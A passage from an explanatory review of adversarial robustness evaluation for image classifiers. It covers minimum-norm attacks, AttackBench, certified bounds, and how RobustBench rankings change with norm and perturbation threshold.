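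For example, suppose the lead is 2 and shrinks by 4 for each unit of l2 distance, so the label changes at a distance of 0.5. For a distance r below 0.5, the attack minimises r² + c(2 − 4r), which is lowest at r = 2c.

| Weight c | Distance at which the search settles | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | label unchanged |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | label unchanged |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | reaches the boundary |
| 1 | 0.5 | reaches the boundary |

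Any c of at least 0.25 works here because the lead shrinks at a constant rate. In a real network, a large c makes the first steps move toward the nearest improvement in f regardless of the perturbation's size, so the attack can end at a misclassified input farther from the original. The attack therefore runs a binary search for the smallest c that succeeds. On MNIST, the smallest successful c gave a distance within 5% of that for the best c 70% of the time, and within 30% of it 98% of the time.

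Carlini and Wagner compared seven versions of f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. They found that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, was the worst. Its gradient is tiny near a confidently classified image and grows steeply near the boundary, so no single c works for the whole path between them.

Searching this thoroughly takes a lot of computation. The comparison used 20 values of c with 10,000 steps for each, or 200,000 steps per search. But it exposed a weakness in defensive distillation, which trains a second network to imitate the outputs of a first. That defence had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, while the new attacks succeeded on every image.

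### An attack that adapts its radius

The fast minimum-norm attack, or FMN, needs neither a fixed threshold nor a penalty weight. As Pintor, Roli and colleagues, in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, describe it, the attack keeps a current radius ε and adjusts it before every gradient step:

- If it has not yet found an error, it sets ε to the current size of the perturbation plus m / ‖∇m‖, the linear estimate of the remaining distance. The norm of the gradient is the dual norm, as before.
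- If the current image is misclassified, it shrinks ε by a fraction γ, and never lets ε exceed the smallest successful perturbation so far.
- If it has found an error before but the current image is classified correctly, it enlarges ε by the fraction γ.

The search then takes one step that reduces the margin m, projects the result onto the new radius and clips it to the valid range. The fraction γ falls during the run, for example from 5% to 0.01%, so the radius swings less around the boundary as the run continues.

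With a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 4, the first radius is 0.5. Suppose the nearest error is at a distance of 0.462. With γ at 5%, the attack succeeds at 0.5 and 0.475, fails at 0.451 and succeeds again at 0.474. Once γ has fallen to 1%, the attack succeeds at 0.469 and 0.465 and fails at 0.460, so it has located the distance to within 1% without restarting.

DDN (Decoupling Direction and Norm), an earlier l2 attack, also alternates between changing the radius and changing the perturbation. On the defended CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues, Pintor and colleagues counted the passes each attack took to get within 10% of its final l2 distance. DDN took 13, FMN 28 and Carlini and Wagner's attack 67. FMN's main advantage over DDN is that it also works for the l0, l1 and l-infinity norms.

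### How a weak search makes a model look robust

Attacks can only overestimate minimal distances, so a poor search always makes a model look more robust than it is. The size of the overestimate varies between models.

The attack by Brendel and colleagues starts from a different image, which the model labels differently from the original. It runs a binary search of up to ten steps between the two images to find the boundary between the two labels, then follows that boundary towards the original. At each step it treats the boundary as flat, using the gradient for its direction, and calculates the move that brings the perturbed image closest to the original while staying within the valid pixel range and a set step length.

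They compared attacks on 1,000 images per model, with five repetitions of each setting and up to 96 settings for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The median l2 distances for four of the models were:

| Model | Carlini and Wagner | DDN | Brendel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarially trained | 3.24 | 1.59 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, trained for provable robustness | 2.78 | 1.95 | 1.62 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
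| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

On the first network, the median perturbation from Carlini and Wagner's attack was 2.8 times the smallest median found. The attack also ranked the two MNIST networks in the wrong order, making the adversarially trained one look more robust although it was less robust under the other two attacks. On CIFAR-10, the three attacks gave almost the same results, so testing only that network would not have revealed the problem.

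The likely cause is a filter that gives black pixels a gradient of zero, like the one Tramèr and Boneh found in an MNIST network trained the same way. An attack that starts at the original image gets no information about those pixels, while one that starts across the boundary is more likely to have a useful gradient at its starting point.

Pintor and colleagues later tested the same MNIST network, using the best settings for each image, and got medians of 4.22 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, 1.71 for DDN, 1.34 for the boundary-following attack and 1.23 for FMN. The first three are larger than in the earlier comparison, probably because the settings and the number of steps differed. With one setting for all images, the four medians rose to 5.15, 2.01, 1.82 and 1.42. A median distance therefore depends on how the evaluator tuned the attack as well as on the attack itself.

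Results for one norm can show that a search in another norm failed. With one setting for all images, FMN's median l1 distance on this network was 4.18, while the FAB attack's was 225.7. A perturbation of a 784-pixel image has an l1 norm at most 28 times its l2 norm. FMN's median l2 distance was 1.42, so the true l1 median is below 40 and FAB's figure is at least five times too large.

Weak searches inflate robust accuracy in the same way. Brendel and colleagues also attacked the adversarially trained MNIST network at an l-infinity threshold of 0.33, just above the 0.3 used in training. Their attack and PGD had agreed closely at 0.3, but at 0.33 PGD left 60.1% of images correctly classified and their attack left 49.1%.

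### AttackBench: comparing the attacks themselves

An attack's published results depend on the models, the software and the amount of computation used to test it. *AttackBench* holds these constant. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. They report 815 experiments in total, but the runs they list add up to 650.

The benchmark allows each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It counts the passes itself, stops an attack that reaches the limit, and keeps the smallest successful perturbation found at any point. Many attack programs return only their last attempt, which may be worse. The benchmark also runs fixed-threshold attacks inside a search over ε, so that every method produces a distance for each image.

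The score is the local optimality described earlier, averaged over the models, so 100% means an attack matched the best distance found for every image. DDN had the highest l2 score on ImageNet, at 98.6%, and tied for the highest on CIFAR-10, at 92.9%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so even the best attacks missed some smaller perturbations that others found.

Two versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, scored very differently. On ImageNet, the version in the AdvLib software library scored 95.9% in l2 and 97.0% in l-infinity, while the original code scored 36.2% and 39.1%. The main difference that Cinà and colleagues identified was the loss. The original code used cross-entropy, while AdvLib used a ratio of differences between the network's output scores. Their summary table nevertheless groups the two versions together.

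In the earlier ten-image example, Model A's mean minimal distance was 6 grey levels. If any distance above 16 is counted as 16, an attack scoring 95.9% on this model would give a mean of about 6.3, and one scoring 36.2% would give about 11.4. The model would look almost twice as robust under the second attack.

Another version of APGD, in the ART library, scored 26% in l1 on CIFAR-10, against 90.9% for the original. It made five random starts at each threshold instead of one, so it used up its passes before reaching the smaller thresholds. Extra restarts normally strengthen an attack, but here they weakened it because the total computation was fixed.

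The score doesn't reflect a failure that every attack shares on an image, because the benchmark then has no better distance to compare them with. Cinà and colleagues also ran almost every attack with its default settings, which puts attacks that need tuning at a disadvantage. In a follow-up paper, they conclude that evaluators should check an implementation before trusting a robustness figure it produces.

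### When ten steps pick the wrong model

A correctly implemented search still fails if it stops too soon. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (September 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues measured this on 42 pretrained vision encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into lists of features for other systems to use. Developers often choose among many encoders, so they have a reason to test each one quickly.

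The researchers trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder and attacked it on 994 images from 100 ImageNet classes, with an l2 threshold of 0.25. The quick test ran PGD for 10 steps and the thorough test ran it for 200, both with five restarts at each of two step sizes. For each encoder they recorded the survival rate, which is the share of correctly labelled images on which the true label still outscored the label that ranked second before the attack.

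The encoder ViT-B/16 had a survival rate of 60.1% after 10 attack steps and 8.4% after 200, while DINO ViT-S/16 lost only 2.0 percentage points. Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. The 10-step survival rate was almost no help in predicting which ones would (rank correlation −0.006), so someone who chose an encoder by it could easily have picked one that the longer attack defeats.

The thorough test took 41.03 hours of graphics-processor time against 2.15 for the quick one. Huang and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign in the quick results. They call it drift:

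drift = (margin lost to PGD − margin lost to one step) / (margin loss that the gradient predicts)

Drift is the difference between the loss an attack achieves in ten steps and the loss it achieves in one. If one step achieves 0.8 and ten steps achieve 1.5, the drift is 0.7. A large drift means that the attack gains a lot by changing direction, so more steps may gain more. The rank correlation between drift and the later fall in survival was 0.811. With enough computation to retest 11 encoders, choosing the 11 with the most drift found 11 of the 17 fragile ones, while choosing by survival rate found five.

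These results come from one kind of attack and very small perturbations. At 224 by 224 pixels, an l2 norm of 0.25 means a typical change of 0.16 grey levels per value. The results show that ten steps can be far too few, but the losses could be smaller for adversarially trained models.

### Four checks on a search

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks that can reveal a failed search even when nobody knows the true distances. Four of them use the robustness curve or the results for individual images.

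A perfect attack's success rate cannot fall as the threshold ε grows, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If the measured rate falls, the search has missed errors at the larger threshold that it found at the smaller one.

**Accuracy must fall to chance at large ε.** In l-infinity, a perturbation of 0.5 is always enough to remove every difference between pictures. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so an attacker can change each one to 0.5 and turn any picture into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that grey picture one label, which is wrong for all the other classes. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy at 0.5 therefore cannot exceed 10%, and a higher measured figure proves that the attack failed.

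MNIST has a similar limit in l2. The median distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is less than 9, so no model can have a median minimal distance above that. But this limit is loose. The 5.15 from Carlini and Wagner's attack is below it, although FMN found a median of 1.42 on the same network.

An attack should succeed on every image when the perturbation can be any size, because the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class. If the model still classifies some images correctly, the attack has a fault. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend extending the curve of accuracy against perturbation size until accuracy reaches zero.

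**Results from different attacks must be combined image by image.** An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack flips images 1 to 5 out of ten and another flips images 4 to 8. Reporting either attack alone would give 50% accuracy, but together they flip eight images, so robust accuracy is at most 20%. When measuring distances, the equivalent is to keep the smallest distance that any attack found for each image.

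Other checks compare attacks. An attack with many steps should beat one with a single step, and an attack that uses gradients should beat one that uses only the model's outputs. If either does not, the model's gradients may be masked. Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate, but it probably would have for ViT-B/16 at 10 steps.

Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. A search can pass every check and still miss a smaller perturbation that causes an error, because the checks detect contradictions but do not determine the true distance to the nearest error.

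### Lower limits from certification

Certification provides the proven lower limits on minimal distance that attacks cannot. Randomised smoothing, the defence that takes the most common answer over many noisy copies of an image, has a simple l2 guarantee. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the network gives the winning label to a share p of the copies, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) shows that no perturbation smaller than R can change the answer, where

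R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the probability below it. A more precise version also uses p₂, the share of the second most common label: R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) notes that the simpler version is never higher, so it is also a valid lower limit.

| Share of copies, p | R when σ = 0.25 | R when σ = 0.5 |
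|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 1.55 |

Changing the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. In the worst case, the region with the right label ends at a flat boundary, Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud. Moving the cloud by R towards that boundary puts its centre on the boundary, and half the copies then get another label. The formula has to allow for this case because it uses only the share of copies that get each label. A real network's boundary may be much farther away.

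More noise does not always increase R. If doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers p from 0.99 to 0.85, R falls from 0.58 to 0.52. In practice, p is estimated from a finite number of copies, which also limits R. If the classifier gives 100,000 copies the same label, an evaluator can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.99993, so R can be at most about 3.8σ. A certified curve for σ = 0.25 therefore drops to zero at about 0.95, however robust the classifier is.

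Another method limits how fast a network's scores can change. If the margin m can never fall by more than K per unit of l2 distance, where K is a Lipschitz constant, the minimal distance is at least m/K. In the earlier example, a margin of 2 fell at a rate of 4 and then 8, and the true distance in that direction was 0.375. With K = 8, the lower limit is 0.25. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains that a network designed with a known Lipschitz constant can certify an image in one forward pass.

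This gives a certified curve with almost no extra computation. One such CIFAR-10 network in the comparisons of *LipNeXt* (2026) has a clean accuracy of 85.6% and certified accuracies of 76.8%, 66.0% and 53.3% at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. These thresholds are l2 norms, though they look like l-infinity thresholds. The largest is 0.42, a typical change of about two grey levels per value.

### The gap between attacks and proofs

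Certified accuracy is the share of images that are correctly classified and provably safe at a given ε. Robust accuracy is at least as high as certified accuracy and at most as high as accuracy under attack, so when these two measurements are plotted against ε, the true robust accuracy curve lies between them.

In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (June 2026), Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma trained networks using interval arithmetic, which calculates the range of values each part of a network could take when every input value may change by up to ε. Small ranges make a network easier to certify. The researchers then tested the same networks in two ways. For each image, they used a verification program to try to prove that no change within ε would alter the classification, and AutoAttack to search for a change that would.

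| Dataset and l-infinity threshold | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.53% | 98.55% | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.98% | 94.64% | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 65.08% | 68.39% | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 28.19% | 31.14% | 2.95 |

For 85 of every 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, the verifier could not prove the network safe at a perturbation size of 8/255, and the attack could not change the network's classification. A stronger attack could therefore lower the network's accuracy under attack by at most 0.85 percentage points.

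Each row is a different network trained for its own threshold, so the smaller gap at 8/255 does not mean that proofs get easier as ε grows. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) found that the gap seemed to widen with ε for fixed networks that label every pixel of a picture. The reasons it gives are weaker certificates at large ε and overly optimistic attack results.

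Narrow gaps also come with lower accuracy. Melis and colleagues trained their certified 8/255 network with help from an adversarially trained network of the same design. The adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 73.55% on clean images and 41.99% under attack, compared with 53.69% and 36.69% for the certified one. But the verifier could not certify the adversarially trained network on any of the first ten images it tried within 1,000 seconds each, so that network's certified accuracy was listed as roughly zero. Its true robust accuracy could be close to 41.99% or well below it.

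The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 in their comparison was 40.39%, from a specialised design called SortNet. The model in 35th place on RobustBench had 59.64% accuracy under attack at almost the same threshold, but that figure is only an upper limit on its robust accuracy.

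## How far published rankings change with norm and threshold

RobustBench is the main public ranking of defended image classifiers. It ranks models by robust accuracy, and each table covers one dataset, one norm and one threshold. These were the leaders in May 2026, according to the list of downloadable models that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues publish with *RobustBench*:

| Dataset | Norm and threshold | Leading design | Robust accuracy | Second place |
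|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2, 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 84.97% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | l-infinity, 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | l-infinity, 4/255 | Swin-L | 59.68% | 59.56% |

The leads are small. With 5,000 test images, the lead on ImageNet comes to six images.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares RobustBench's models with undefended ones, puts a different network, MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, at the top of the first table, with a robust accuracy of 75.28%. Croce and colleagues list it second, at 73.10%. Bunzel used the AutoAttack result, while RobustBench aims to show the lowest accuracy that any known attack has reached, so a further attack probably lowered the network's accuracy by 2.2 points and moved it to second place.

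Croce and colleagues restrict which defences may enter the table so that one standard attack is reliable. A model must have useful gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and contain no optimisation loop. They argue that defences without these properties often only make gradient-based attacks harder, unless they come with a proof. When Bunzel counted the table's 98 defended CIFAR-10 models for l-infinity in July 2026, none dated from after 2024.

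### Whole curves for 30 models

A table with one threshold cannot show whether its ranking would hold at another. Scionis and colleagues tested this by measuring whole robustness curves for 30 defended models under the l0, l1, l2 and l-infinity norms, with 1,000 images for each model and norm. Twenty of the models (C1 to C20) classify CIFAR-10 images and ten (I1 to I10) classify ImageNet images.

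All ten ImageNet models were trained against l-infinity attacks. Of the CIFAR-10 models, twelve were trained against l-infinity attacks, four against l2, two against l0, one against l1, and one against l1, l2 and l-infinity together.

AutoAttack does not return a distance for every image, so the researchers needed an attack that does. They started from seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN and a version of APGD that adjusts its radius as FMN does. They added restarts from random points and runs aimed at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong labels. Each run could use up to 1,000 passes through the model, so running everything would take tens of thousands of passes per image.

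The researchers used a simple procedure to find a combination of attacks that needed fewer passes. Starting with no attacks, they repeatedly gave more passes to whichever run most raised the average score per extra pass. This was the optimality score from *AttackBench*, averaged over 17 of the 30 models. For example, they would choose a run that raises the average by 0.6 points for 200 passes over one that raises it by 1 point for 500. They recorded the combination at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes, then tested it on the other 13 models, where the average scores were within 0.4 points of those on the first 17.

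The table compares the 12,000-pass combination with AutoAttack on those 13 models.

| Norm | Models on which it matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve | The same at the standard threshold | Average robust accuracy compared with AutoAttack's |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points lower |
| l2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| l-infinity | 10 | 5 | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the l-infinity thresholds where people normally use it, and the new combination was stronger in l2. The largest difference was for I3 at an l2 threshold of 3.0, where AutoAttack left 20.3% of images correctly classified and the combination left 15.5%. The comparison of whole curves is less exact because Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at only ten thresholds per model and joined the results with straight lines.

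The choice between these two attacks hardly affects the order of the CIFAR-10 models in l-infinity, and it matters much less than the choice of norm or threshold. At 8/255, apart from ties, only C1 and C18 change places, and they are within half a point of each other under both attacks.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues summarise each curve with a score that they call the Defense Optimality Index. For every image, they take the largest minimal distance that any model in the group achieved. These distances describe an imaginary best model, which does as well on each image as the most robust real model for that image. The index is then

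area under the model's accuracy curve / area under the best model's accuracy curve

The area under an accuracy curve equals the mean distance, so the index is also the model's mean distance divided by the mean of the best distances. A score of 100% would mean that no other model did better on any image.

The earlier ten-image example shows how this works. Suppose the distances for models A and B are listed in the same order of images:

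- model A: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 9, 12, 16;
- model B: 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8;
- best of the two: 0, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9, 12, 16.

The best distances average 7.3 and both models average 6, so both score 6/7.3 = 82%. However, B is far ahead of A at a threshold of 4 and far behind it at 8.

Scionis and colleagues list the index's dependence on the pool of models as a limitation. Adding a third model with a distance of 20 on the first image and zero on all the others would raise the average best distance to 9.3 and lower A and B to 65% each, even though neither model had changed. To limit this effect, the researchers fixed their pool and released it as a common reference.

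Adding a model scales all the existing scores in a given norm by the same factor, because they share a denominator, so the order of those models doesn't change. Ranking models by the index gives the same order as ranking them by mean distance and has the same weaknesses. A few very robust images can raise a model's score, and the score mixes robustness with clean accuracy.

### The same networks in two norms

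The CIFAR-10 models rank very differently under l-infinity and l2. The robust accuracies below are from the 12,000-pass combination, and the ranks (out of 20) are based on the index.

| Model | Norm used in training | Accuracy at l-infinity 8/255 | Accuracy at l2 0.5 | Rank in l-infinity | Rank in l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | l-infinity | 66.7% | 62.7% | 1 | 16 |
| C12 | l-infinity | 61.9% | 66.7% | 6 | 6 |
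| C11 | l2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 12 | 1 |
| C5 | l2 | 30.1% | 70.4% | 17 | 5 |
| C8 | l1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 16 | 3 |

C6 (Gowal and colleagues) leads C11 (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli) by almost 23 points in l-infinity but trails it by more than 14 in l2. Sampling error with 1,000 images cannot explain differences this large.

Across all 20 models, the rank correlation between the l-infinity and l2 index scores is 0.05, so a model's rank in one norm is almost useless for predicting its rank in the other. Even this low correlation is raised by three models that come last in both norms. Among the other 17, the correlation is −0.55, so models near the top in l-infinity tend to be near the bottom in l2.

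Most of this reversal occurs because the models were trained against attacks in different norms. The top 11 models in the l-infinity ranking were all trained against l-infinity attacks, and the top five in the l2 ranking were trained against l2 or l1 attacks. This fits the geometric argument that different norms allow different kinds of perturbation.

Some of the reversal remains among the 11 models trained with the l-infinity norm. C6 still falls from first place in l-infinity to tenth in l2, and the rank correlation between the two norms is 0.30. But ten of the 11 have l2 scores between 54% and 61%, so small differences can move a model several places. The scores of the ten ImageNet models are further apart, and the models keep nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

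Rankings also reverse when the sparse norms, l0 and l1, are included. C16, which was trained against l0 attacks, comes first in l0 but eighteenth in l1, l2 and l-infinity. C9, which was trained against three norms at once, comes second in l0 and third in l1 but only seventh in l2 and fifteenth in l-infinity. RobustBench has no tables for l0 or l1, so its rankings cannot show strengths or weaknesses under those norms.

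### The same training methods in two norms

RobustBench's l2 and l-infinity tables for CIFAR-10 list separately trained networks, even though many of the same names appear near the top of both. The WideResNet-70-16 that leads the l2 table has a clean accuracy of 95.54%, while the network from the same paper in the l-infinity table has 93.25%. The tables therefore compare training methods across norms without testing any one network in both, so the shared names do not contradict the reversals described above.

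Training methods rank in nearly the same order under the l-infinity and l2 norms. In the list published by Croce and colleagues, 14 combinations of paper, architecture and type of training data appear in the tables for both norms. The first seven are in the same order in both, and none of the 14 moves by more than two places. The sample is selective, though, since researchers may be more likely to train an l2 version of a method that already works well in l-infinity.

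The l-infinity table is therefore a fairly good guide to choosing a training method, even for l2, but a poor guide to choosing a trained network to download unless the network will face perturbations in the norm it was trained for.

Risse and colleagues reported an exception in 2020. They compared two small CIFAR-10 networks, one trained for l-infinity robustness and the other for l2. Both were trained with the same combination of adversarial training and a penalty that pushes decision boundaries away from the training images. The l-infinity network was more robust in both norms. It was also more robust than a network trained with a method that aims for robustness in every lp norm.

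The size of the training perturbations may explain part of this result. The l2 version was trained with a threshold of only 0.1, a typical change of less than half a grey level per value, so most of its curve covers perturbations larger than those it was trained on. The result shows that training for a norm does not guarantee the best robustness in that norm, but not that l-infinity training is generally better for l2. The four l2-trained models that Scionis and colleagues tested all scored higher in l2 than every l-infinity-trained model.

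Risse and colleagues found that the usual thresholds could reverse a comparison between networks even where the curves in the two norms looked similar. The l2-trained network was more robust than the all-norm network at 2/255 in l-infinity, but less robust at 0.1 in l2.

### The same networks at different thresholds

Risse and colleagues also showed that the ranking can change within one norm. They tested five CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, each with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. The table gives the error rate under l-infinity attacks, so lower is better.

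| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Robust loss | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Boundary penalty with adversarial training | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Boundary penalty for all norms | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Of the four defences, adversarial training has the lowest error at 1/255, the second-highest at 4/255 and the highest at 8/255. All three thresholds are within the range that papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use, so a paper could have reached a different conclusion with each one.

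Some of these ranking changes matter more than others. The robust loss overtakes adversarial training at about 2/255, estimated by linear interpolation, and is 19 points ahead by 8/255, which is a real difference between the methods. Adversarial training's fall to last place is due to a difference of only one point.

Scionis and colleagues ranked more recent models with AutoAttack at ten thresholds and found many changes in order. Under the l2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models had best and worst ranks at least five places apart. Under l-infinity, all ten ImageNet models had best and worst ranks at least two places apart.

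These counts cover the whole range of thresholds, so a single extreme threshold can produce a large change in rank. The ranking is close to a ranking by clean accuracy at very small thresholds, and depends on the few images still classified correctly at very large ones. Rankings at either extreme are therefore weak evidence about whether the usual table is misleading.

For a reader of RobustBench, it is more useful to compare a model's rank at the standard threshold with its rank by the index. When both ranks use the 12,000-pass results, the l-infinity rankings change less. No CIFAR-10 model moves by more than two places. On ImageNet, only I3 moves by more than one, from first to fourth, and it led at 4/255 by a single image in 1,000.

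The ranking changes more in l2 on CIFAR-10. C8 rises from fourteenth place at a threshold of 0.5 to third by the index, and C9 rises from fifteenth to seventh. These two models rise furthest; one was trained against l1 attacks and the other against three norms. C20 falls from seventh to eleventh. On ImageNet, the l2 order barely changes.

### Crossings near the standard threshold and far beyond it

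Whether a change in ranking matters depends on where the curves cross. At the standard l2 threshold of 0.5, C6 and C8 have almost the same robust accuracy, 62.7% and 62.2%, a difference of five images. A slightly different threshold could put either one clearly ahead. On the index, C8 scores much higher than C6, 73.9% against 54.2%. Their order at 0.5 is therefore a weak reason to prefer C6.

At a threshold of 0.5, C19 leads C9 by 70.3% to 58.9%. Scionis and colleagues plotted both curves and found that C9 overtakes C19 only beyond that threshold. C9 scores slightly higher on the index, at 60.4% against 59.5%, but C19 is still the better choice for someone who needs protection only up to 0.5.

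In l-infinity, they report only one pair whose order changes only at perturbations above the standard threshold. At 4/255 on ImageNet, I3 leads I1 by 54.1% to 45.3%, but I1 is ahead at larger perturbations. Their tables imply at least one more l-infinity crossing, because I3 leads I4 by almost three points at 4/255 but I4 has the larger area under its curve. That crossing could be above or below 4/255.

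RobustBench's own figures show that curves also cross below the standard threshold. Its tables give clean accuracy, which is the value of each model's curve at zero. Among the ten leading CIFAR-10 models for l-infinity listed by Croce and colleagues, 16 of the 45 pairs are in opposite orders at zero and 8/255, so their curves must cross in between. Twelve of those pairs include one of two models that combine an ordinary network with a robust one. These two have clean accuracies above 95% but rank sixth and eighth at 8/255.

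The most extreme change in rank is that of an undefended WideResNet-28-10, which the list includes for reference. Its clean accuracy of 94.78% would put it third of 76 at a threshold of zero, but it comes last at 8/255, where its robust accuracy is 0%. Bunzel measured the difference in clean accuracy across the defended models by comparing each with an undefended model of the same or a similar design. The defended models' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower in the CIFAR-10 table for l-infinity and 3.5 points lower in the l2 table.

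The gap between two models can also change greatly while their order stays the same. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, one network's robust accuracy fell from 73.0% at a threshold of 0.1 to 8.4% at 0.2, while a counterpart trained with perturbations of up to 0.2 scored 75.3% and 68.2%. The counterpart ranks higher at both thresholds, but its lead grows from about 2 points to about 60. A ranking at 0.1 would be correct but would leave out the main difference between them.

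### One threshold or a whole curve

A fixed threshold makes results easy to compare. Researchers who submit a new model to RobustBench can compare its score with dozens of earlier ones without retesting those models. Croce and colleagues also argue for standardisation because attacks designed for one defence take a lot of time and differ from study to study. They still welcome such attacks as a supplement, especially where AutoAttack's output indicates that its result may overestimate robustness.

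Testing at one threshold also used to take much less computation than producing a whole curve, but the difference has shrunk. AutoAttack stops working on an image once the model misclassifies it, so the number of passes depends on the model. In l-infinity, Scionis and colleagues measured an average of 192 passes per image for C16, which misclassifies every image under attack, and 6,691 for C19. Their 4,000-pass combination produces a whole curve with fewer passes than AutoAttack uses on C19 at one threshold. On the CIFAR-10 models, the combination's robust accuracies at 8/255 were within 0.6 points of AutoAttack's. AutoAttack still needs far fewer passes for weak models.

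The ranking by the index was the same at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes for six of the eight combinations of dataset and norm.

Scionis and colleagues suggest rejecting weak candidates early. Suppose an established model's curve was measured with 12,000 passes, and a new model's curve is already below it after 4,000. Further attacks can only lower the new model's curve, so it cannot catch up with the established model's measured curve. Their example is C6 and C9 in l-infinity. The argument applies to measured curves rather than true ones, because a better attack might also lower the established model's curve.

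A fixed threshold is easiest to defend when it matches a stated threat. If a system has to withstand changes of up to eight grey levels, its accuracy at 8/255 is the relevant figure, whatever its robustness to changes of 20 levels. In that case, a whole-curve score can be less useful than accuracy at a single threshold. For example, C8's third place in l2 would be no reason to choose it over C19 if perturbations never exceeded 0.5.

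As Risse and colleagues objected, researchers seldom justify the thresholds they use. Without a reason to prefer 8/255 to 6/255 or 10/255, an advantage that exists only at 8/255 matters little. The simplest way to check for such an advantage is to plot results as a curve across thresholds.

The index still depends on a choice of thresholds, although Scionis and colleagues present it as a ranking that requires no reference threshold. It gives equal weight to every threshold up to the largest distance that any model achieved on any image, which is a judgement about which perturbations matter, and probably not one that many users would make deliberately. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area cannot show whether a model is stronger at small or large perturbations, and advise users to look at the part of the curve that matters for their purpose. An area up to a stated cut-off would make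 the judgement explicit.

Their curves could also overstate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients, because every attack in their pool uses gradients. AutoAttack offers some protection because it includes one attack that needs only the model's outputs. RobustBench's entry rules exclude many defences that hide their gradients anyway, but a developer who tests a new defence with only the gradient-based attacks would have neither safeguard.

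The evidence from these 30 models favours keeping single-threshold tables for models trained and evaluated under the l-infinity norm, because the tables give almost the same order as the whole curve and are easy to read. The case for curves is much stronger in l2, and in any table that mixes models trained for different norms. A leaderboard could keep its present ranking and also publish the minimal distance found for each test image. For CIFAR-10 that is 10,000 numbers per model, which anyone could use to calculate robust accuracy at any threshold.

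## Where the usual thresholds come from and what they mean to a viewer

Rankings can change with the threshold, so the choice of threshold needs a reason. Risse and colleagues knew of no reason for the usual values, which researchers seem to use mostly because earlier papers did.

The table gives an early source for each common threshold, though it may not be the first. For l-infinity, the grey levels show the largest change to any value, and for l2 they show the RMS change.

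| Threshold | Grey levels | Early source | Reason given there |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l-infinity 0.3 | 76.5 | Mądry and colleagues | none |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255 | 8 | Mądry and colleagues | none |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 2.3 | Croce and colleagues, following earlier papers | the true label should stay the same |
| ImageNet, l-infinity 4/255 | 4 | Croce and colleagues, following earlier papers | the true label should stay the same |
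| ImageNet, l2 3.0 | 2.0 | unclear | unclear |

Mądry and colleagues wanted the allowed perturbations to capture "perceptual similarity between images", but they did not argue that 0.3 or 8/255 does so. Their networks then became standard targets for new attacks, which probably helped the two thresholds spread.

Croce and colleagues say that researchers chose the established thresholds so that no allowed perturbation should change an image's true label, but they cite no test of this. They list no l2 threshold for ImageNet, though 3.0 was standard by the time Scionis and colleagues ran their comparison in 2026.

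### The reasons that researchers did give

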